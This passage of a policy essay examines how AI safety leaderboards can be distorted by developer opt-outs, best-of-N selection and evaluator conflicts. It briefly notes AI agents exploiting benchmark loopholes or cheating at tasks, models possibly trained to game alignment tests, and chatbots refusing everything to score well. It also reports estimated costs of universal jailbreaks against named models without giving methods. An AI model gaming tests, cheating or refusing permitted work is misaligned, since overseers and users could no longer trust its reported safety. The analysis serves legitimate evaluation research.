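One of ARC Prize's rules for its main leaderboard requires commercial APIs to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many paying customers has strong reason not to fit its model too closely to one test. This may discourage models built specially for the test, but it also keeps out small companies. A safety leaderboard with such a threshold would reveal little about products from start-ups, which may have fewer people working on safety.

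### Fresh prompts and expiry dates

Retesting the winner on fresh prompts removes selection luck however many variants the developer tried, so unlike a submission cap, it doesn't require the operator to know who controls which account. Retesting doesn't correct the evaluator's mistakes.

Under a related rule, ARC Prize accepts certain open-source submissions only if their scores on public and hidden questions are close. The permitted gap is 10 percentage points for the first version of its test, 3 for the second and 15 for the third, partly because the public and hidden tasks differ in difficulty. A safety leaderboard would need a much smaller limit. If a chatbot has a violation rate of 2% on each of two equally difficult sets of 12,000 prompts, the difference between the two results has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, so a gap of half a point would deserve investigation.

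Comparing a developer's scores on the practice prompts and the hidden test can reveal that the developer trained on the practice prompts. It won't catch a developer who took the hidden test ten times and kept the best result, because a lucky hidden-test score may still be close to the practice score.

An expiry date limits how long a lucky or outdated score can mislead readers. AILuminate partly does this by requiring developers to describe results from a replaced version of the benchmark as "obsolete" and unsuitable for safety decisions. Ghosh and colleagues list periodic retesting of all systems among the measures MLCommons adopted. But a grade can still last longer than the product it describes if the benchmark version hasn't been replaced.

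Retesting all 15 systems in the English table of September 2025 once would require 180,000 replies. A good system could also lose its grade through bad luck. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 0.08% has a 74% chance of earning "Excellent" on one test, so it has only a 55% chance of earning it on two independent retests. A chatbot with a rate of 0.125%, which is too high for the grade, has about a 3% chance of earning it on both. An operator could reduce unfair losses by combining results over time, provided the system had not changed.

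Leaderboards should keep expired scores visible and clearly labeled. Otherwise, a developer with a bad score could wait for it to disappear, much as American health plans with low scores stopped publishing them.

### Refusals and removals

Naming the developers that refuse shows readers how many are missing, though it doesn't recover their scores. The opt-out list on the French AILuminate page does this, but MLCommons could make it more informative by separating developers that prohibited testing from those that asked for their results to be omitted. Readers have more reason to suspect a developer that withdraws after seeing its result than one that refused beforehand. ARC Prize has a similar rule for partial results, under which it states when it has left out one of a model's reasoning settings and explains why.

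An operator also needs to publish its criteria for inclusion. Without them, it can't show that an absent developer refused, and a developer may be able to avoid the list by calling its product a preview.

Removal rules can cause the same problem as refusals. To stop Arena from retiring open models more often than proprietary ones, Singh and colleagues suggest retiring the lowest-scoring 30% within each of the proprietary, open-weight and open-source groups. This would keep strong open models in Arena's comparisons.

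Deleting discontinued models from a safety leaderboard would be a mistake. Even if the operator treated every group alike, the deletions would raise the visible average, just as opt-outs by the least safe developers do. A fixed test has little need for deletions, since old entries don't compete with new ones for votes. The operator can mark a model as discontinued and keep its score.

### AILuminate's rules and their enforcement

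MLCommons discourages methods that raise a system's AILuminate result without making it correspondingly safer, and may exclude systems that use them. For example, it does not let developers study the topics in the hazard categories and then tune a chatbot to refuse questions about them. A breach would be hard to prove, because a chatbot that refuses every question about weapons might have been tuned for the test or might come from a cautious company.

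Developers also may not advertise a grade for a system they have since changed, and must clearly label the changed system as untested. MLCommons can check compliance through technical measures and periodic declarations from developers. It can restrict the use of its trademarks, correct the record publicly or permanently ban the system.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the permanent ban as applying to the system under test. That may be a mild penalty for a developer that replaces its models every few months. ARC Prize can bar the party responsible, which would also exclude that party's later models.

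MLCommons also prohibits publishing unofficial AILuminate results, including those from practice tests, though developers may share them internally if they label them as unofficial. Anyone who quotes an official grade must state the system, language, benchmark version and retrieval date, and may compare the grade only with others from the same version and language.

These rules limit best-of-N selection, but as written they also stop an independent researcher from testing a chatbot whose developer opted out and publishing the result. This makes it harder for outsiders to fill gaps in the table. MLCommons is more permissive with MLPerf. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* include an example of a company publishing a result labelled "unverified". AILuminate could allow the same for independent tests while still barring developers from advertising their own practice results.

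MLCommons does not appear to have publicised any ban or correction under the AILuminate rules. Developers may be complying, or breaches may be going unnoticed.

Other leaderboards have enforced their rules. ImageNet's organisers asked Baidu not to submit entries for a year, and LMArena added the downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick to its table. An agent called OB-1 had not used the correct time limits on Terminal-Bench, a leaderboard for AI agents that carry out computing tasks. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench asked OB-1's developers to resubmit and returned the agent to first place once they had, according to its *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025).

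Terminal-Bench has since announced broader checks in its *Leaderboard Integrity Update*. An AI judge will examine every successful attempt in a submission for signs that the agent exploited a loophole. Submitters can challenge its findings, and Terminal-Bench plans to release the judge so they can check their work before submitting. Operators can enforce this kind of rule because they can inspect how the agent completed each task. Operators of a safety leaderboard who see only a chatbot's replies have less to inspect, and they can't tell from those replies how many variants the developer tried in-house.

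### When compulsory publication keeps developers away

Forbidding developers to withdraw results limits best-of-N selection, but it can make survivorship bias worse. It makes taking part riskier, so developers that expect a bad result may stay away.

Suppose five developers have chatbots with true violation rates of 1% to 5%, and the test has 1,000 prompts. Under the permissive rule, each developer tests ten equally safe variants and publishes the lowest result. Under the strict rule, each developer gets one try and cannot withdraw, so the two with the least safe chatbots do not enter. The table shows the average results.

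| Developer | True rate | Permissive rule: lowest of ten | Strict rule: one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| B | 2% | 1.3% | 2% |
| C | 3% | 2.2% | 3% |
| D | 4% | 3.1% | Absent |
| E | 5% | 4.0% | Absent |
| Average | 3% | 2.2% | 2% |

The strict rule makes every published score accurate on average, but it puts the average for the whole table slightly further from the truth. A buyer choosing between A and B should prefer the strict rule. Either rule would mislead a regulator that wants to know how safe chatbots are in general, and under the strict rule the regulator would see no scores from the two developers it should worry about most.

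If E were the only developer to stay away, the strict table would average 2.5%, which is closer to the truth than the permissive table's 2.2%. Luck matters less on a larger test, so with 12,000 prompts the permissive table would average about 2.8%. Losing even one developer would then distort the average more than all the best-of-ten selection. The operator of a large test should therefore be especially careful not to drive developers away just to remove a small amount of luck.

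The example favors the permissive rule because it assumes that D and E publish their results, when in practice they might withdraw them. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 30% chance of a "Good" grade and a 70% chance of a "Fair", and that a "Good" would help it as much as a "Fair" would hurt. It will take the test if it can withdraw a "Fair", but not if it must publish whatever grade it gets. Readers never see a "Fair" from this developer under either rule, so the strict rule only removes the 30% chance that they would see a "Good".

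Whether the strict rule does more harm than good therefore depends on how many weak developers would take part and publish under the permissive one. An operator could estimate this from its own records by comparing the results developers published with those they withdrew. The operator largely avoids the dilemma if it can test products without the developer's consent.

### Delayed publication and private first tests

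Delaying publication until a fixed deadline protects a developer's launch plans without letting the developer hide a result forever. ARC Prize publishes results for unreleased models no later than 30 days after their public release, and results for models that are already public no later than 30 days after testing ends. Sponsors cannot extend these deadlines.

A delay should reassure developers who worry about leaks. It does little for D and E in the example, because their bad results still become public. It also means buyers may have to choose a product during its first month without seeing the score.

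ARC Prize's deadline for an unreleased model depends on when the model is released, so the deadline may never arrive for a variant that the developer never releases. An operator that allowed several private tests under such a rule would still have a best-of-N problem. The operator could fix this by publishing the results of all related variants once the developer releases one of them.

Anonymous publication, which MLCommons uses for its draft tests, is another compromise. If D and E agreed to appear anonymously, the strict table's average would return to 3%, but buyers still wouldn't know which two chatbots to avoid. Anonymity would also offer little protection on such a small leaderboard, since readers who knew the five participants could work out which two were unnamed. It offers more protection among 39 systems, the number in MLCommons' draft jailbreak test.

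A private practice test, such as the one MLCommons offers developers before including their systems, can give developers a chance to fix problems before a public test. If D and E each used their practice results to cut their true violation rates by one percentage point, and all five developers then took the official test, the published and true averages would both be 2.6%. D's and E's customers would also have safer chatbots.

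A practice test works only if developers commit to publication before they see its result. Otherwise, they can use the result to decide whether to opt out. Ideally, the developer would commit, take the practice test, fix what it can, and then take one official test on fresh prompts. Some developers would still refuse to commit, but the chance to improve first should make the offer more attractive than immediate publication.

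## Who chooses the models and publishes the results

An operator does not need a developer's commitment if it can pick released products itself, test them and publish whatever it finds. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard works this way, so developers cannot stay out or withdraw a bad result.

### Testing without submission

FAR.AI launched the board on July 29, 2026 with four models. It ran the same attacks on each under identical conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated what an attacker with its automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The tests covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse, among other domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives these results:

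| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; above $14,000 |

The developers of the two weaker models would have had the most reason to avoid a voluntary board. If they had stayed out, no model in the table would have broken for less than $14,000.

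The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, so the results do not show which of the two stronger models is harder to break. The estimates also assume a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI found that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. It warns that a model without a known universal jailbreak is not certified secure.

Even when developers don't submit models, the operator chooses which ones to test. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try others, so overall security depends on the weakest models the attacker can access. A test of four leading models cannot identify the weakest ones. A model from Meta, Mistral or DeepSeek might be cheaper to break than Grok 4.5, but the July results would not show it.

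The operator also chooses the dates. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Sol and Google had released several Gemini 4 models, so half of the products in the July table had successors.

Retesting only the models with bad scores can introduce bias. Suppose five chatbots all have a true violation rate of 2%, and the operator tests each on 1,000 prompts. The worst result will average about 2.5% by chance. If its developer complains and the operator replaces the score with a new one, the table's average falls from 2.0% to 1.9%, although no chatbot has become safer. Retesting every model, or a random sample, avoids this bias.

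Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wants outside assessors to allow developers time to fix problems before the findings are published. Customers benefit from the fixes, but the leaderboard operator should publish the scores of both the original and repaired systems so that readers can see how the original did.

The choice of tests also matters. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) announced a safety index that combines five tests. Its score rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, so a model cannot come first by refusing everything. The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context.

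Industry partners identified those first harms as the most concerning. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both build models, and with support from about two dozen other organisations, some of which also build models. Developers may therefore influence what a table measures even if they cannot withdraw from it. There is a reasonable case for starting with uncontroversial harms, but a high score is no evidence of how a model handles the omitted ones.

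The index also treats open and closed models differently. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined attacker could do with each, but a company that adds a filter to an open-weight model needs a different score, as with DeepSeek-R1.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, comes closer to covering the whole market. Gray Swan writes its own private tests, runs them on new releases and promises to publish every result. By early December 2026 the tracker had reports on 78 models, but only 54 had results for safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and only 20 for how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra had 16 results, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, had nine.

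These gaps probably have more to do with Gray Swan's time and priorities than with the models' scores, which makes them less worrying than opt-outs. They still prevent some comparisons, so readers should compare models one test at a time.

### Permission and access

Outsiders who test released models can face legal trouble. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that trying to obtain harmful replies violates developers' usage policies. Many companies promise not to pursue people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, but they often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer this protection. Gleave heads FAR.AI, so he has a direct interest in easier testing, though he also has unusual experience of the obstacles.

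OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks when Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, both companies required researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreements covered all findings, and Anthropic's applied even to flaws it had already fixed. Such agreements give developers another way to withhold results. If three of ten researchers break a model and those three have signed, the public will hear only from the seven who failed.

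Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks is more open. Researchers can join without signing a non-disclosure agreement and can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with the company. Anthropic created the programme after the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5, reportedly because of a cyber jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

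*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safe harbour for people who test models in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules and not to suspend their accounts. A leaderboard operator needs both promises, because a developer can stop a test by closing the operator's account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends a safe harbour, but only for testers who follow established good practice, so that it doesn't excuse careless or harmful work.

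A safe harbour would protect tests of released products, but some questions need deeper access. Someone testing a public service may be unable to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is hiding it. Limits on the number of requests can also make a test too small to give a clear answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels of access for outside evaluators:

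| Level | What evaluators can do | Information they receive | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read replies | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Inspect the model fully and fine-tune it | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

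Charnock and colleagues also note that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer and deeper tests should miss fewer dangers, but they take up developers' staff time and increase the risk that someone leaks trade secrets or details of the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers could mostly manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as restricted accounts and secure reading rooms.

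Deeper access requires the developer's consent, which is a drawback for a leaderboard. Brundage and colleagues observe that when an assessment uses non-public information, developers can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication. The operator learns more about each model but can again include only models whose developers agree to take part.

Unequal access can also penalise developers who allow closer testing. Suppose two chatbots each have 100 serious weaknesses. Evaluators with ordinary access find five in the first chatbot, while evaluators with full access find 20 in the second. The second developer will look four times worse because it allowed a better test. An operator should therefore rank models using only tests it can run on all of them, and report deeper assessments separately.

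### Who pays the evaluators

More people are asking how independent outside evaluators are as companies give them a larger role. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported these doubts as OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators. The best-documented funding arrangements are those of organisations that assess individual models rather than run leaderboards, but leaderboard operators face the same choice between developers' money and other funding.

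Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging developers. Apollo argues that a healthy evaluation industry should pay evaluators fairly, as established industries do, and generally asks for the market rate until better mechanisms exist. It refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on that company's evaluation.

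Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026 and received no money from AI developers as organisations in 2025, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. But unrestricted personal donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. Transluce lets no funder control its publications and discloses relevant funding alongside its findings.

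Both policies address obvious conflicts of interest, but less direct ones remain. An evaluator paid a fixed fee may still lose the next contract if it publishes harsh findings. A donor who works at Anthropic may own shares in the company and care about its reputation. Transluce's disclosure at least lets readers take this into account.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a minimum standard that Transluce follows. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps because it misses recent employment and pending job offers and lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister before assessing that company. Transluce's minimum rule for removing staff from an evaluation covers interests held through a spouse or dependant,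 so it would not automatically apply to the sister's shares, although staff must also report other potential conflicts.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. An evaluator that needs early access to the next model has a reason to please its developer, even if the developer doesn't pay it. This applies to FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many of the companies it might rank. Its harsh results for Grok and Gemini show that such ties don't always lead to flattering scores, but not whether it was equally strict with every company.

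Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, a form of best-of-N selection.

An experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests that changing who picks and pays the auditor can make audits more accurate. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced occasional checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their emissions. AI developers could similarly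 pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators. However, the Gujarat auditors measured a physical quantity that others could check, and a good safety evaluation is harder to define.

### What the law requires

Neither European nor Californian rules require developers to publish comparable safety scores, and the US government has not announced such a requirement under its voluntary framework.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | US framework of June 2026 |
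|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Law since January 2026 | Voluntary |
| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they used it | Government access before release |
| Who sees results | Regulator; public summaries where necessary | Public summaries | Government |
| Comparable public scores | No | No | No known duty |
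| Public disclosure of every failed test | No | No | No known duty |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Meta said it would not sign the code, so it has to show compliance by other means. The European Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

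Before putting a model on the market, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes their evaluation results. They must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They publish summaries only as far as these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details. The AI Office may therefore receive bad results that buyers do not see.

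The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think the Code's different standards of good practice correspond to their three access levels, but the Code does not specify this. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from the evaluation nonprofit METR, shows a demanding interpretation of "appropriate". Its imaginary developer gives outsiders access to the most capable versions of its models, including versions with minimal safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning.

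The Code also has a limited safe harbour that bars signatories from retaliating against outside evaluators who receive access for testing after release, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This would stop a signatory from using a permanent non-disclosure agreement with these evaluators to hide a bad result, but the safe harbour doesn't cover everyone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account.

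California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They can remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must say what kind of information they removed and why. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

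SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer to stay silent about catastrophic risk, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements on the subject. But each company chooses its own tests. One may report a score for biological misuse and another a written judgement, so their results can't be ranked against each other. The law also doesn't require developers to report how many variants they tried before release. Most of the harms that AILuminate covers, such as defamation and bad medical advice, fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

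The US framework comes from an executive order of June 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order called for voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In the same month the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, so developers may not feel free to refuse access. In early November the administration was still declining to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models the government has tested or how those models performed.

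Companies' record on earlier commitments to the US government suggests that voluntary promises produce uneven disclosure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators derived from promises first made in 2023. By the end of 2024, the companies had published evidence of meeting 53% of the indicators on average, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. Nobody had created a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

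A company with a low score may have kept its word without publishing evidence. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but they might have good reasons to keep those protections secret. The public cannot distinguish poor compliance from poor disclosure, and an empty cell in a table of safety results is ambiguous in the same way.

### What clinical trials show

Medicine has unusually clear evidence of what happens when companies choose which tests to publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. Companies had registered these trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when seeking approval for the drugs, so the researchers could compare the FDA's judgement of each trial with what appeared in medical journals.

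| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA considered 51% of the trials positive, but 48 of the 51 trials published in journals (94%) appeared positive there. The drugs' average effect also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data (0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31).

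Unpublished trials explain only about half of the gap between 51% and 94%. The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73%, to be positive. The rest of the gap came from 11 trials whose articles presented disappointing results as positive. A rule that only required companies to publish something about every trial would not have prevented this.

Trial registration addresses both problems. Before enrolling patients, researchers record the trial and its planned main outcome in a public registry, so other people can notice a missing trial or a switched outcome. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that researchers had not registered in advance. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to report results to a public database, normally within a year of collecting the main data.

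Clinical trial sponsors often missed the legal deadline for reporting results. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% by the time of the check. The US government could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and organisations that ran many trials complied more often than those that ran few.

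Several parts of this system would suit AI safety tests. A developer could register the exact system, the test and the pass mark before an official run, then report the result whatever it was. Fixing the main score in advance would stop the developer from testing nine hazards and advertising the best three. A regulator or operator could also keep a confidential record of every official run, which would let researchers repeat Turner's comparison and measure how much selection had distorted the published scores. The low compliance rate suggests that someone should check for missing results automatically and impose penalties early.

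Other parts of the drug-trial system would work badly for chatbots. A drug trial needs patients, doctors and usually an ethics committee, so many people know that it took place, whereas a developer can test a chatbot in-house overnight and outsiders may never find out. The FDA can also withhold approval from a company that doesn't provide its trial data, but chatbots generally need no such approval.

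A drug result that arrives a year late is still useful because the molecule stays the same for decades, but a chatbot may have a successor within months. AI results would therefore need to appear at release or soon afterwards, as under ARC Prize's 30-day rule.

Registering every test would also be impractical, because developers may test hundreds of checkpoints while training one model. A narrower rule could require developers to register only the tests they use to justify a release or advertise a product.

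### The case against compulsion

The cost of compulsory testing would depend on the test. Sending a chatbot 12,000 prompts is cheap for a large company. Expert assessments of biological risk take far more work, and giving testers deep access takes up the time of the developer's own security staff. Small companies would find this hardest, which is a good argument for a revenue threshold like SB 53's. But the threshold would also make weaker products from small companies more likely to go untested.

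The need for secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing everything than against testing. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about leading models should stay confidential. They propose giving the public a summary and giving the full report to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Readers can learn little about how a developer built its model from a violation rate, but they could learn much more from a complete log of the model's failures that includes the unsafe replies.

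A mandatory test would also give every developer a reason to train for the same score. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment tests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them across models.

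If a law mandated one benchmark now, a poor measure could become hard to replace. Legislators could instead let an agency choose the tests, rotate the prompts and retire measures that stop working. They could also start by requiring developers to disclose the tests they already use. The resulting scores would not be comparable, but researchers would learn more about which tests should become standard.

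Publishing hazardous details is a more serious danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that criminals could use a powerful jailbreak if researchers revealed it before the developer fixed it. They favour delaying publication for a limited time, then giving a general description without full prompts or harmful replies. Even a bare score can help an attacker. Buyers and attackers can both see in FAR.AI's table that Grok 4.5 was the easiest of four models to break. FAR.AI published the figures but withheld some of its attacks.

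Compulsory disclosure could also discourage testing. If developers must publish every result but have no duty to test, their safest commercial choice may be not to test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who fear that liability already deters companies from documenting risks, because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." A duty to publish would therefore work better alongside a duty to take a minimum set of tests. Developers could then run extra tests in private but could not avoid the official ones.

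These objections are weakest for tests of everyday harms such as defamation or unqualified medical advice, where an overall grade gives an attacker little help and testing is fairly cheap. They are much stronger for tests involving biological and cyber weapons. A regulator could require those tests and see the full results, while the public would learn only whether a model met the standard.
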